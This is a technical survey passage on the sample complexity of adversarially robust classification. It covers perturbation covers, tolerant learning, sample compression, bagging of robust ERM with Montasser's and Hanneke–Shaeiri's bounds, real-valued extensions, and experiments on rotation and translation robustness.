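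Computers store images with limited precision, so the ball around a digital image is already a finite list. At r = 8/255, an 8-bit image of 3,072 numbers has at most 17^3072, or about 10^3780, alternatives. The list gives exact results for every classifier, provided the adversary must submit an image in the same format.

A sample size proportional to k, like the published bound for mixtures, is useless here, but ln k is only about 8,700. For a class with d = 10, keeping the expected gap between robust training error and robust true error below 0.05 requires about 70 million examples under the uniform convergence formula, compared with about 87,000 without an adversary.

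This count depends on the file format. With 16 bits per number, the same radius allows 4,113 values, and ln k rises to about 25,600. The images look the same, but the bound on the number of examples nearly triples, and it grows without limit as the precision increases.

### Grids and smooth scores

A *cover* of a set at scale η is a finite collection of points such that every point of the set is within η of one of them. To cover an l-infinity ball of radius r, we can divide each coordinate's interval, which has length 2r, into pieces of length 2η and use the midpoints. This takes r/η points per coordinate, so

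k = (r/η)^p and ln k = p ln(r/η).

For a ball in any other norm, a lemma that Awasthi and colleagues use gives a cover of at most (3r/η)^p points.

A cover is useful when nearby inputs have similar losses. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the input, then

worst loss on the grid ≤ worst loss in the ball ≤ worst loss on the grid + Lη,

because the worst point in the ball is within η of some grid point. The linear classifier with w = (2, −1) had a margin of 0.9 on its example and a worst-case margin of 0.15 at r = 0.25. A grid with ten points per coordinate has η = 0.025, and its outermost points are 0.225 from the centre in each coordinate. The worst margin on the grid is 0.9 − 3 × 0.225 = 0.225, which differs from the true worst case by exactly Lη = 0.075.

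That grid has 100 points. With 3,072 coordinates it would have 10^3072 points, and ln k would be about 7,100. A network whose loss changes ten times as fast needs a grid ten times as fine, which doubles ln k.

There is no such inequality for the 0–1 loss, which jumps at the decision boundary. Suppose the input is the single coordinate 0 with label 1, r = 0.1, and the grid is −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1. A classifier that outputs 1 where the score |z − 0.03| − 0.01 is positive, and 0 elsewhere, is correct at all five grid points but wrong between 0.02 and 0.04. A finer grid would include a point where this classifier is wrong, but for any grid there are other classifiers whose mistakes all lie between the grid points. This is why no grid works for the unlearnable class of Montasser and colleagues.

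Requiring a margin solves the problem. The score in the example is 1-Lipschitz and equals only 0.01 at the grid point 0.05. If every grid point had a score above Lη = 0.025, the score would be positive in the whole ball. In general, if m(z) is the classifier's margin at z,

P(m ≤ 0 somewhere in the ball) ≤ P(m ≤ Lη somewhere on the grid) ≤ P(m ≤ Lη somewhere in the ball).

The middle probability involves only finitely many points per example, so the finite-list argument gives uniform convergence for it when the thresholded scores have finite VC dimension. A learner can therefore minimise the share of training examples whose margin is Lη or less somewhere in the ball. Its robust error will then be at most slightly above the lowest such share that any classifier in the class achieves on the true distribution. Raman and colleagues prove this for any three losses ordered in this way and call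 it *sandwich uniform convergence*. The learner does not need the grid because it never computes the middle loss.

One can also exclude isolated mistakes by assumption, as the "nice" and "regular" conditions do. If every mistake lies in a ball of radius α on which the classifier is constant, then a cover at scale α always has a point in that ball, provided the cover extends slightly beyond the perturbation set.

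### Covering the classifiers instead

Many published adversarial bounds use covers of the hypothesis class rather than of the ball. If two scoring functions f and g differ by at most τ at every input, then their lowest values over any set U(x) also differ by at most τ, and so do their highest values. So a finite set of functions that approximates every function in the class to within τ also approximates their worst-case scores to within τ. This holds whether U(x) is a ball or a finite list, and it doesn't require a distance between inputs.

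*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses it to apply an upper bound for ReLU networks to adversarial training unchanged. However, the functions must be close at every input, and many ordinary bounds only require them to be close on average or on the sample. Two networks that agree on the whole sample can still disagree on its perturbations, so *Bridging the Gap* (2024) treats the size of a cover for the adversarial losses as its main problem.

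An early solution was to cover the weights. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) covers a layer with m weights and Euclidean norm at most b using at most (3b/u)^m weight matrices at scale u. The logarithm of this number is proportional to m, so the sample size needed grows with the number of weights in the network. Awasthi and colleagues also cover the permitted weights in their bound for networks with one hidden layer. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses covers for deeper networks. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024) estimates the cover of the adversarial losses from a cover of the predictors that accounts for the perturbation ball.

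These methods need numerical scores. Any two distinct 0–1 classifiers differ by 1 at some input, so an infinite class of them has no finite cover of this kind at scales below 1.

### Tolerance

In tolerant learning, the learner only has to match the best robust error in H at the larger radius (1 + γ)r. This makes a finite list possible for every class of finite VC dimension. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022) introduced this target in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*. They argue that nobody knows exactly how small a perturbation must be to be harmless, so it makes little sense to insist on the best possible error at one precise radius.

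In 2025 Ashtiani and colleagues gave a method that covers the whole input space with a grid. For l-infinity balls, a spacing of 2γr puts every point within γr of a grid point.

1. For each training example (x, y), list the grid points within (1 + γ)r of x.
2. Run RERM with these lists to obtain a classifier h.
3. Label each new input z with h's answer at the grid point nearest to z.

Suppose the final classifier is wrong at some z within r of x. Then h is wrong at the grid point nearest to z. This point is within γr of z, so it is within (1 + γ)r of x and belongs to the list. Therefore

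robust error of the final classifier at radius r ≤ robust error of h on the lists ≤ robust error of h at radius (1 + γ)r.

For example, let r = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, and let the grid consist of the multiples of 0.1. The adversary can move the input 0.32 anywhere from 0.22 to 0.42. The larger interval, from 0.17 to 0.47, contains the grid points 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The final classifier uses only h's outputs at these three points, so an isolated mistake in h at 0.33 does not affect the final classifier here.

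Each list has at most (2 + 1/γ)^p points. For γ = 0.1 and a small colour image, ln k is at most about 7,600, so a tolerance of 10% leads to nearly the same sample size as counting 8-bit images. This bound does not depend on the image format, unlike that count. Up to further logarithmic factors, the number of examples is of order d log(k)/ε² in the agnostic case, and d log(k)/ε if some classifier in H has zero robust error at the larger radius.

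The other method in the 2025 paper runs RERM at the larger radius and smooths the resulting classifier h over balls of radius γr. The finite list appears only in the proof. If the smoothed classifier is wrong at z, then h is wrong on at least half of the ball of radius γr around z. This small ball fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^p of the large ball around x, so h is wrong on at least half that fraction of the large ball. By VC theory, there is a list of about d(1 + 1/γ)^p points, up to constants and logarithms, on which every classifier in H that is wrong on this much of the large ball makes at least one mistake. The logarithm of the list's length is about log d + p log(1 + 1/γ).

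Ashtiani and colleagues (2022) analyse a simpler method that resembles common practice. The learner moves each training input to a random point within distance (1 + γ)r, runs an ordinary PAC learner on the result, and smooths the classifier. Because the mistakes that matter may fill only a tiny part of the ball of radius (1 + γ)r, the ordinary learner must reach a tiny error. The sample size is therefore of order d(1 + 1/γ)^p/ε, where p is the number of coordinates. With γ = 0.1 and p = 10, the factor (1 + 1/γ)^p is about 26 billion.

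Boosting avoids this exponential growth. The error of a boosted vote falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the error is small enough after a number of rounds proportional to p log(1 + 1/γ), plus a term in log n. The resulting sample size in the agnostic case is of order dp log(1 + 1/γ)/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

They also show why random perturbations are not enough without tolerance. In a version of their example, the inputs are −1 with label 0 and 1 with label 1, each equally likely, and the adversary can move either by any distance less than 1. The threshold at 0 has zero robust error, and every other threshold has a robust error of 1/2. A finite sample of random perturbations leaves a gap around 0, and the learner cannot tell where in the gap to put the threshold. With any tolerance, the ranges the two inputs can be moved to overlap at the larger radius, so no threshold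 has a robust error below 1/2 there. The learner then meets its target even if its threshold misses 0, but only because the target has become much easier.

*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* extends the idea from balls to arbitrary bounded sets U(x) in p-dimensional space. Here γ is a distance, and the learner competes with the best robust error after every set has grown by γ in all directions. Without tolerance, arbitrary sets can make every proper learner fail, even for linear classifiers whose decision boundary passes within a fixed distance of the origin. With tolerance, a version of RERM learns these classifiers from on the order of

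p² log(pD/(εγδ))/ε²

examples, where D is the largest diameter of any U(x).

This version first enlarges the sets by a random distance of up to γ. The lowest robust training error might jump at certain distances, but it can rise by at most 1 in total between 0 and γ, so large jumps are rare and a random distance probably avoids them. The learner needs RERM for this, because if it can only draw random points from U(x), it may need a number of draws exponential in p to find a small region that changes which classifier is best.

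### Cells on which the classifiers agree

Grids and tolerance both make ln k proportional to p, because the list must come close to every perturbation. We can avoid this by choosing the list according to the classifiers' answers. Any N classifiers divide the input space into *cells*, which are groups of inputs that receive the same N answers. To find out which of the N classifiers fail on U(x), we only need to test one point of U(x) from each cell that U(x) meets. This test is exact even if U(x) is infinite, and it also works for votes and mixtures of the N classifiers.

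There are 2^N possible patterns of answers, but most of them do not occur. Sauer's lemma, applied with inputs and classifiers swapped, limits the number of cells to C(N,0) + … + C(N,d*), which is at most (eN/d*)^(d*) once N exceeds d* + 1. For example, N different thresholds cut the line into N + 1 cells. In the plane, where d* = 2 for halfspaces, 100 lines create at most 5,051 cells, compared with about 1.3 × 10^30 possible patterns. For halfspaces with p coordinates, d* = p, so the dimension affects the count again, but this time through the hypothesis class, and the size and shape of U(x) do not matter.

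A ball can still meet infinitely many cells if we use all the classifiers in an infinite class. Montasser and colleagues therefore use only classifiers that RERM can produce from small subsets of the training sample. In the realizable case, they run RERM on every subset of s training examples, where s is proportional to d. This gives at most C(n,s) classifiers, and ln k is at most of order dd* log(n/d).

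With n = 1,000, s = 10 and d* = 10, there are up to 2.6 × 10^23 classifiers, and ln k is at most about 530. This bound is far below the 8,700 for 8-bit images and also holds for continuous inputs, but no computer could run RERM 10^23 times.

The d log k bound also does not apply directly to this list. It assumes that the lists do not depend on the sample, but the cells do, because the classifiers come from it. Montasser and colleagues boost over one point from each cell, much as with finite lists, and use a different argument to show that the resulting vote works on new examples. The learners that Montasser and Hanneke and Shaeiri published in 2026 make these devices unnecessary as far as sample size is concerned.

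### From balls to lists

Results for balls are harder to carry over to lists because many of them rely on the ball's geometry as well as on which alternatives it contains.

Adversarial training uses two gradients, one with respect to the network's parameters and one with respect to the input. The parameter gradient also works for lists, since the learner can find the worst item and take a training step on it. The input gradient describes the effect of small changes, and a list may not contain any. For text, one can still encode each word as a vector and use the input gradient to estimate which replacement would raise the loss most. The estimate is exact if the loss is linear in the encoding. Otherwise it is only a guide to which items to try first. If the attack then computes the loss on the actual item, that loss is a lower bound on the worst loss over the list.

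The penalty r‖w‖₁ carries over only if every input has the same list of shifts. Certificates require only a distance, which need not be the l-infinity distance. No classifier can be robust to an l-infinity ball large enough to cover the deletion of a white pixel. In the Euclidean norm, this deletion moves a black-and-white image by 1, and a Euclidean ball of radius 1 contains far fewer images. A certificate for this ball is possible for many images and would cover the deletion of any single pixel.

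For text, the number of changed words is a natural distance. Suppose an adversary can replace any one word of a 20-word message with any other word. A smoothed classifier can run a base classifier on five randomly chosen words of the message, repeat this many times, and return the most common label. Each draw includes the replaced word with probability 5/20 = 1/4. Otherwise the base classifier gets the same words and gives the same answer, so its probability of being right falls by at most 1/4. If it is right on more than 75% of draws for the original message, the most common label is still right after any single replacement, however large the vocabulary. For two replacements, the base classifier must be right on about 95% of draws, and for three this argument gives no guarantee.

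This certificate works because every alternative leaves most of the message unchanged. It does not help with the list {x, 1 − x}, which for an image is the picture and its negative, because nearly every pixel changes.

Tolerance does not carry over directly either. Ashtiani and colleagues point out that enlarging a set by a factor of 1 + γ has no meaning without a metric. They mention a related result by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, which enlarges the sets by applying two perturbations in succession. For balls, this doubles the radius, as γ = 1 would. If the adversary can delete up to one word, the enlarged set contains all deletions of up to two words. But the list {x, 1 − x} stays the same, so the learner's task gets no easier.

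If every x is on its own list U(x), and x is on z's list whenever z is on x's, we can define a distance that turns the lists into balls. Let two different inputs have distance 1 if they are on each other's lists and distance 2 otherwise. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, and the ball of radius 1 around x is U(x). However, the ball of radius 1 + γ is the same set for every γ below 1, so tolerance makes no difference.

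The 2022 bounds of Ashtiani and colleagues apply to general metric spaces, with the *doubling dimension* in place of p. This is the smallest D such that 2^D balls of half the radius can cover any ball. With the invented distance, a ball of radius 1/2 is a single point, so covering a list of k items takes k such balls, and D is at least log₂ k. For γ below 1, the tolerant sample size is then at least of order d log k, which is no better than the finite-list bound that uses no distance.

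## Learners that need no limit on the perturbations

RERM returns a single classifier, and the adversary can search U(x) for any point where that classifier fails. Larger sets can contain more such points, so the sample size RERM needs can grow like log k. An improper learner can run RERM on many parts of the sample and let the resulting classifiers vote. To make the vote wrong, the adversary must find a single point where about half of them fail. The sample size for this learner does not depend on U, so one theorem covers l-infinity balls, finite lists and every other perturbation map.

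### Votes that a few examples determine

Montasser and colleagues proved the first theorem of this kind in 2019, using *sample compression*. Suppose an algorithm builds its classifier from only s of the n training examples, and the classifier has zero robust error on the whole sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its robust error is at most

(s ln n + ln(1/δ))/(n − s).

The proof first fixes which s examples the algorithm uses and their order. The other n − s examples are then independent of the resulting classifier. If its robust error exceeds ε, it has zero robust loss on all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−s). There are at most n^s ordered choices of s examples, and a union bound over them gives the formula. As with finite classes, the robust loss of a fixed classifier on an example is either 0 or 1, so the bound does not depend on the size of U(x). With s = 100,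 n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the robust error is about 9%.

The learner therefore needs a robust vote that depends on few examples. It runs RERM on every subset of about d training examples, up to a constant factor. It then divides the perturbations into cells so that each of the resulting classifiers gives a single label to each cell, and boosts over one perturbation from each cell. In every round, boosting needs a classifier with a weighted error below 1/3. Ordinary PAC theory guarantees that there is a set of about d perturbations such that every member of H that is right on all of them has a weighted error below 1/3. Running RERM on the training examples that these perturbations come from gives a classifier that is right on every perturbation in the set, so its weighted error is below 1/3.

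As in the 2020 method built on a PAC learner, a vote of about d* of the boosted classifiers is enough for zero robust training error, so s is of order dd*. The sample size in the realizable case is therefore of order dd*/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. For linear classifiers, this is about d²/ε. In general, though, d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which makes dd* equal to 20,470 for d = 10. The method also makes on the order of n^d calls to RERM.

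For the agnostic case, Montasser and colleagues reuse the realizable learner. They run RERM once to find the largest part of the sample on which some member of H makes no robust mistakes. They then boost the realizable learner on this part, reweighting whole examples instead of single perturbations. The final vote makes no more robust mistakes on the full sample than the best member of H does. If the realizable learner needs M examples to reach robust error 1/3 with probability 2/3, the agnostic learner needs about M/ε², up to logarithmic factors, so reducing M also improves the agnostic bound.

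### The best learner for a given map

The 2019 bound left open whether the factor d* was necessary. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) addressed this in *Adversarially Robust Learning* by constructing a nearly optimal learner for each combination of H and U. They extended the conflict graph from single inputs to whole data sets. Each point of the new graph is a data set of n examples that some member of H classifies without robust error. A line joins two data sets if they differ in only one example, and the two versions of that example have different labels and share a perturbation z.

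The learner gives every line a direction in advance. When it has n − 1 training examples and receives an input z, it considers every example (x, y) that could have produced z and that some member of H can classify robustly together with the training examples. If both labels are possible, the directions determine its prediction. A data set's *adversarial out-degree* is the number of its examples that have at least one outgoing line. The learner's expected robust error is at most the largest out-degree divided by n, so it chooses the directions to minimize this maximum. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected robust error is at most four times what any other learner can guarantee with n.

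The graph also defines a dimension that is finite exactly when H is robustly learnable under U, and that determines the sample size up to logarithms. This dimension can be far smaller than d. For example, halfspaces on inputs with infinitely many coordinates have infinite VC dimension, but if the adversary can change all but ten of the coordinates arbitrarily, the learner can ignore the unreliable ones and learn a halfspace in ten dimensions. Montasser and colleagues could only show that the new dimension is at most about dd*, but they conjectured that it is at most a constant times d.

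Their learner uses U(x) for every x. RERM and adversarial training use only the perturbations of the training examples, and the 2022 paper proves that this can greatly increase their robust error. The proof uses infinitely many triples, each with a positive input, a negative input and a third point z. Every classifier in H labels the positive and negative inputs correctly, and H contains every labeling of the third points. In each triple, either the positive or the negative input can be perturbed into z, but never both. A learner given all of U can therefore determine the correct label of each z without any training data. A learner given U(x) only for its training inputs has to guess in every triple it has not encountered. If the data are spread evenly over 3m triples, its expected robust error after m examples is at least 1/6.

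The VC dimension is infinite in this example too. The 2026 results show that a learner does not need the rest of U when d is finite.

### Bagging

*Bagging*, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same learner on many random resamples of the data and combines the resulting predictors by vote. In August 2026, Montasser proved that bagging removes d* from the sample size when the learner is RERM.

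1. Pick a random whole number t from n/4 to n − 1.
2. Draw t examples at random, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
3. Run RERM on them and keep the classifier it returns.
4. Repeat this N times, where N is of order d* + log(1/δ), and output the majority vote.

In the realizable case, the vote reaches robust error ε using on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples. This is the rate of ordinary learning, so no learner can improve on it for every U by more than a constant factor. The proof also confirms the 2022 conjecture.

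The size of U(x) does not matter because the vote changes the order in which the adversary and the learner move. Suppose the adversary must pick one perturbation φ(x) for each input x before the learner draws its sample. This is an ordinary learning problem, in which the functions h(φ(x)) form a class of VC dimension at most d. RERM makes no mistakes on the perturbed training inputs, because it classifies every perturbation of each training input correctly. Results on ordinary learning then imply that, for a fresh input x, two classifiers trained on separate samples are both wrong at φ(x) with probability at most of order d/n.

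This bound holds for every φ, including the one that picks the perturbation of each x that fools RERM most often over all possible samples. So for all but a fraction of order d/n of the inputs, no perturbation fools more than, say, a tenth of the classifiers that RERM might return. Writing h_S for the classifier that RERM learns from sample S, this argument controls

E over (x, y) of [ sup over z in U(x) of P_S( h_S(z) ≠ y ) ].

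The expected robust error of a single run of RERM is

E over (x, y) of P_S( h_S(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ).

In the second expression, the adversary sees the classifier before choosing z, so φ can be different for every h. The functions h(φ(x)) may then vary much more than H, which is why the bound for RERM includes log k. In the class that no proper learner can learn, the second expression can be at least 1/4 at any sample size, while the first tends to 0.

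The learner has only one sample, so it resamples it to imitate fresh ones. If it makes n − 1 draws with replacement from n examples, it misses any particular example with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. If at least half of the classifiers trained without an example are wrong at one of its perturbations, then at least 18% of all the resampled classifiers are wrong at that perturbation. The argument above, applied to the sample itself, shows that this can happen for at most a constant multiple of d examples.

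### A proof by counting subsets

In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri, working independently of Montasser, published the same realizable rate. They used a different resampling scheme and a proof that needs only counting, and they also gave an optimal agnostic bound. Both papers disclose help from AI models, and Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main ideas emerged while they were working with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

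*Binomial bagging* keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on the examples it keeps. Its exact form runs RERM on all 2^n subsets of the sample and takes the majority vote. The proof uses a leave-one-out test on any n examples that some member of H classifies without robust error. For each example i, the test trains the vote on the other n − 1 examples and checks whether it is robustly correct on example i. If q is the number of examples on which the vote fails, the claim is that q ≤ 60d for every n and U.

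For each failed test, we fix one *witness*, a perturbation zᵢ in U(xᵢ) that the vote gets wrong. Training without example i uses the 2^(n−1) subsets that omit it, and at least half of the resulting classifiers are wrong at zᵢ, which is at least a quarter of the classifiers from all 2^n subsets. So the classifier from a random subset is wrong on average at q/4 or more of the q witnesses.

Therefore, at least 1/16 of the subsets yield a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of the witnesses. Let g be the fraction of such subsets. The average is then at most gq + (1 − g)q/5, which is at least q/4 only when g ≥ 1/16.

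Each classifier gives a pattern of right and wrong answers at the q witnesses. By Sauer's lemma, H produces at most M = (eq/d)^d patterns when q > d + 1, so some pattern with at least q/5 mistakes must come from at least 2^n/(16M) different subsets.

But RERM is right on every perturbation of the examples it trains on. If a subset's classifier is wrong at zᵢ, the subset must omit example i. All the subsets that produce this pattern therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do that. Comparing the two counts gives

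2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is 16 × 163.1^d, which is smaller for every d ≥ 1. The gap widens as q grows, so q is below 60d. For d = 10, this bound is 600, but solving the inequality numerically gives q ≤ 348.

The argument uses the set U(x) only to choose the witnesses. Each failed test needs one witness, and neither the size of U(x) nor the witness's distance from the original input matters. The analysis of a single RERM has to allow for every classifier failing at a different perturbation, so it counts labelings of all nk points on the lists. Here one fixed classifier, the vote, fails each test, so Sauer's lemma is needed only for labelings of q points.

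The difference appears in the unlearnable class, where each classifier fails at its own m traps within a block of 3m inputs. Take a sample of n ≤ 2m different inputs from the block, numbered from 1 to n. In the worst case, RERM breaks ties by returning a classifier that fails on the lowest-numbered example missing from its training set and otherwise only on inputs outside the sample. A single run of RERM without example i therefore fails on example i, so it fails all n leave-one-out tests.

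In the vote, a subset produces the classifier with a trap at example i only if it contains all the examples from 1 to i − 1. Among the subsets that omit i, all meet this condition when i = 1, half when i = 2, a quarter when i = 3, and so on. The vote therefore fails the first test, passes the second because a tie counts as 1, which is the correct answer, and passes all the others.

Because each of n + 1 independent examples is equally likely to be the one left out, a vote trained on n examples has an expected robust error below 60d/(n + 1). When d = 10, 12,000 examples are enough to keep this error below 0.05, or about 7,000 with the numerical solution.

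To guarantee a small error with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a vote on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1, then take the majority of these votes. When the majority fails on an example, at least half of the votes are wrong at the same perturbation of it. The majority's robust error is therefore at most twice the average robust error of the votes, which is small with high probability.

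### When every classifier makes mistakes

In the agnostic case, RERM may fail even on examples it trained on, so the counting argument no longer works. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare mistakes on retained and omitted examples. Let r be the smallest number of robust mistakes any member of H makes on the sample. For each example i, let zᵢ be the perturbation on which the largest fraction of the classifiers trained without i are wrong, and let pᵢ be that fraction. They toss a coin for each example to decide whether to keep it, then run RERM on the examples kept.

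On the retained examples, the resulting classifier makes at most as many robust mistakes as the best classifier for the full sample. That is r/2 on average, because each of the r mistakes survives the coin toss half the time. On the omitted examples, it is wrong on average at half of p₁ + … + pₙ witnesses. The difference between the two counts is a sum with one random sign per example, so Rademacher complexity limits its average to order √(dn), even if the classifier were the member of H that makes it largest. Therefore

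p₁ + … + pₙ ≤ r + C√(dn)

for some constant C. The average of the pᵢ estimates the robust loss of a mixture that picks one of the classifiers at random, so this loss exceeds the lowest robust error in H by at most about C√(d/n) in expectation.

The learner still has to turn the mixture into a single classifier. A majority vote could double the error, so the learner instead answers 1 when at least a fraction u of the classifiers answer 1, and it chooses u on held-out data. If u were uniformly random between 0 and 1, the chance of failing on an example would equal the mixture's loss on that example. So at least one fixed threshold has a robust error no higher than the mixture's average loss. Finding a good threshold takes little data because the problem has VC dimension 1.

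The full method averages the fractions over votes trained on the first t examples, for t from n/3 to 2n/3, and uses the last third of the sample to choose u. With probability at least 1 − δ, its robust error exceeds R, the lowest robust error in H, by at most a constant times

√(R(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

At R = 0 this bound becomes the realizable rate, and for any R it gives the ordinary agnostic sample size, (d + log(1/δ))/ε². If d + log(1/δ) = 15 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.005 for R = 0.01 and 0.021 for R = 0.25, leaving out the constant. Montasser also gives an agnostic bound, using the reduction from 2019, but it multiplies d by an additional factor of log² n.

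### Competing with the best mixture

These agnostic theorems compare the learner with the best single classifier in H, which can make the guarantee empty. In the earlier example with three corruptions and three classifiers, every classifier has robust loss 1, so any learner meets the guarantee, even though the uniform mixture of the three classifiers has a loss of only 1/3.

We can adapt the argument about retained and omitted examples to a learner that competes with the best mixture instead. For each subset of the sample, the learner finds the mixture with the lowest total robust loss on that subset, then averages these mixtures over all subsets. Let r now be the lowest total loss of any mixture on the whole sample. The retained examples contribute at most r/2 on average, as before. At fixed witnesses, a mixture's loss is a weighted average of its members' losses, so its sum with random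 signs is at most the largest of its members' sums. The limit of order √(dn) therefore still applies.

The averaged mixture's expected robust loss is thus within order √(d/n) of the best mixture's for every U. An expected excess of ε requires at most on the order of d/ε² examples, with no factor of k. Repeating the procedure on about log(1/δ) separate samples and choosing the result that does best on held-out data makes the guarantee hold with probability 1 − δ.

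The earlier bounds for mixtures, such as kd/ε², require training loss and true loss to be close for every mixture at once. This argument does not, and it leaves open how much data uniform convergence over mixtures needs. For finite lists, the algorithm of Feige and colleagues can find a nearly optimal mixture on each subset using ordinary ERM. Its running time still depends on k, but the number of examples needed does not.

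### How often the learner must call RERM

Running RERM on all 2^n subsets is computationally infeasible, but a random selection of them is enough. The number needed depends on d*, as it does for boosted votes. Montasser's method needs on the order of d* + log(1/δ) calls to RERM in total, while Hanneke and Shaeiri's needs on the order of d* + log(n/δ) for each value of t. Both methods can make these calls in parallel, whereas boosting rounds must run one after another.

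In ordinary learning, a majority vote of three ERM runs achieves the optimal rate. Montasser proves that robust learning can require many more calls to RERM. For every d and every sample size n, he constructs classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 for which d* − 1 calls can be too few (2,046 calls when d = 10). If a learner has access to H only through RERM and makes at most d* − 1 calls, then for some class in this family and some robustly realizable distribution, its robust error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

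The case d = 1, where d* = 3, illustrates the idea. The class is very large, and at each perturbed point, either all classifiers agree or all but one do. Suppose two calls return f₁ and f₂. The adversary can perturb inputs with label 1 to a point z where only f₁ answers 0, and inputs with label 0 to a point z′ where only f₂ answers 1. Then f₁ answers 0 at both points and f₂ answers 1 at both, so the learner cannot tell from these two classifiers which point should get which label. The construction also shuffles the points so that the training data give almost no information about the correct labels.

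Any third classifier f₃ outputs 1 at z and 0 at z′, so the majority of the three is correct at both. With larger d, the adversary can split the returned classifiers into two groups in the same way, as long as there are fewer than d* of them. The class is so large that RERM is unlikely to return the one classifier with zero robust error, even with a large training sample.

Bagging also improves methods that build RERM from weaker tools. Given a perfect attack oracle and an online learner of Littlestone dimension L, the earlier method whose sample size did not depend on L needed a number of oracle calls linear in L but exponential in d and d*. Montasser reduces the exponential factor to a polynomial, which answers a question left open in 2021. For tolerant learning, the sample size no longer depends on the number of coordinates or on the tolerance.

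All of this assumes that RERM is feasible. Montasser concludes that an efficient algorithm for RERM is enough for efficient robust learning in the realizable case. But for large unstructured lists, or for neural networks with norm-ball perturbations, even computing the robust loss on one example may be too hard.

Adversarial training is only an approximation, and the proofs do not cover it. They require a classifier trained on example i to be right on every perturbation in U(xᵢ). If PGD misses a damaging perturbation, the network may misclassify it even after training on that example, so a mistake no longer implies that the example was omitted from training. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would improve robustness to new attacked inputs or reduce robust overfitting.

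### Numerical outputs

Compression also works for functions whose outputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Attias and Hanneke (2024), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*, allow any perturbation map for which x belongs to U(x). They measure the loss on (x, y) by the largest value of |h(z) − y|^p over z in U(x), where p ≥ 1 is here an exponent. Every class whose fat-shattering dimension is finite at all scales is learnable in this sense, with about

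fat(ε/p) · fat*(ε/p)/ε²

examples, up to logarithms. Here fat* is the fat-shattering dimension after inputs and functions swap roles. Like d*, it can be exponentially large.

The proof for classifiers does not carry over directly to numerical functions, because boosting relies on reweighting the examples, and this has no effect on a function that is moderately wrong on all of them. Attias and Hanneke solve this by giving each training example its own cutoff, close to the loss of the best function in the class on that example. A function counts as wrong on an example only if its loss exceeds the cutoff. The learner combines many functions and predicts their median. Because numerical outputs rarely coincide exactly, the proof also replaces the division into cells with a cover, which gives each perturbation a representative where every function has nearly the same value as at the perturbation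 itself.

They also study a simpler loss with one cutoff η for all examples. A function fails on an example if some perturbation moves its output η or more away from the label, and the learner may use a slightly larger cutoff, η + β. Learning takes about fat(β) · fat*(β)/ε examples in the realizable case and about fat(β) · fat*(β)/ε² in the agnostic case.

A variant of the algorithm predicts the average of the functions instead of the median. It needs more data, about fat³ · fat*/ε⁵ with both dimensions at scale ε/p, but it is proper whenever the class is convex, since the average then belongs to the class. This is consistent with the failure of proper learning for classifiers, because a class of 0–1 classifiers with more than one member is never convex.

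For the absolute loss (p = 1), the argument about retained and omitted examples gives a bound that does not depend on the dual dimension. The learner averages the functions that RERM returns on random halves of the sample. At any witness, the loss of the average is at most the average of the losses, so the earlier steps still apply. For any U, the expected excess loss is then at most twice the largest Rademacher complexity of the class on n points.

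For linear functions whose weight vectors and perturbed inputs have Euclidean length at most 1, this complexity is at most 1/√n, so about 400 examples are enough for an expected excess of 0.1. The compression bound gives about a million examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, because fat(0.1) and fat*(0.1) can both be around 100. This learner is also proper when the class is convex, as it is here.

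## Whether a defence against one kind of adversary works against the other

The learners in the previous section can handle any perturbation map U, but they must train against the map they will face. Their guarantees extend to another map V only if V(x) lies inside U(x) for every x. A slight rotation of a photograph can change many pixels by a lot, so the result falls outside any small l-infinity ball around the original. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a network trained on the ball classifies the rotated photograph correctly.

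### Rotations and translations

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) lets the adversary rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction. The paper replaces this continuous set with a grid of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, so each image has 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 alternatives. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on unaltered images, followed by the share of images that the network classifies correctly at every grid point.

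| Training | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% / 26.0% | 92.6% / 2.8% | 76.0% / 31.4% |
| L-infinity perturbations | 98.7% / 1.2% | 80.2% / 6.0% | not tested |
| Random rotations and shifts | 99.5% / 95.8% | 90.0% / 58.9% | 66.0% / 32.9% |
| Worst of ten random rotations and shifts | 99.5% / 97.3% | 91.3% / 69.2% | 76.1% / 52.8% |

Training against the l-infinity ball barely improved accuracy under shifts and rotations on CIFAR-10, and made it much worse on digits. The drop on digits was mainly due to shifts. With shifts alone, the l-infinity-trained network was 34.1% accurate and the ordinary one 89.8%, while with rotations alone the two were about equal.

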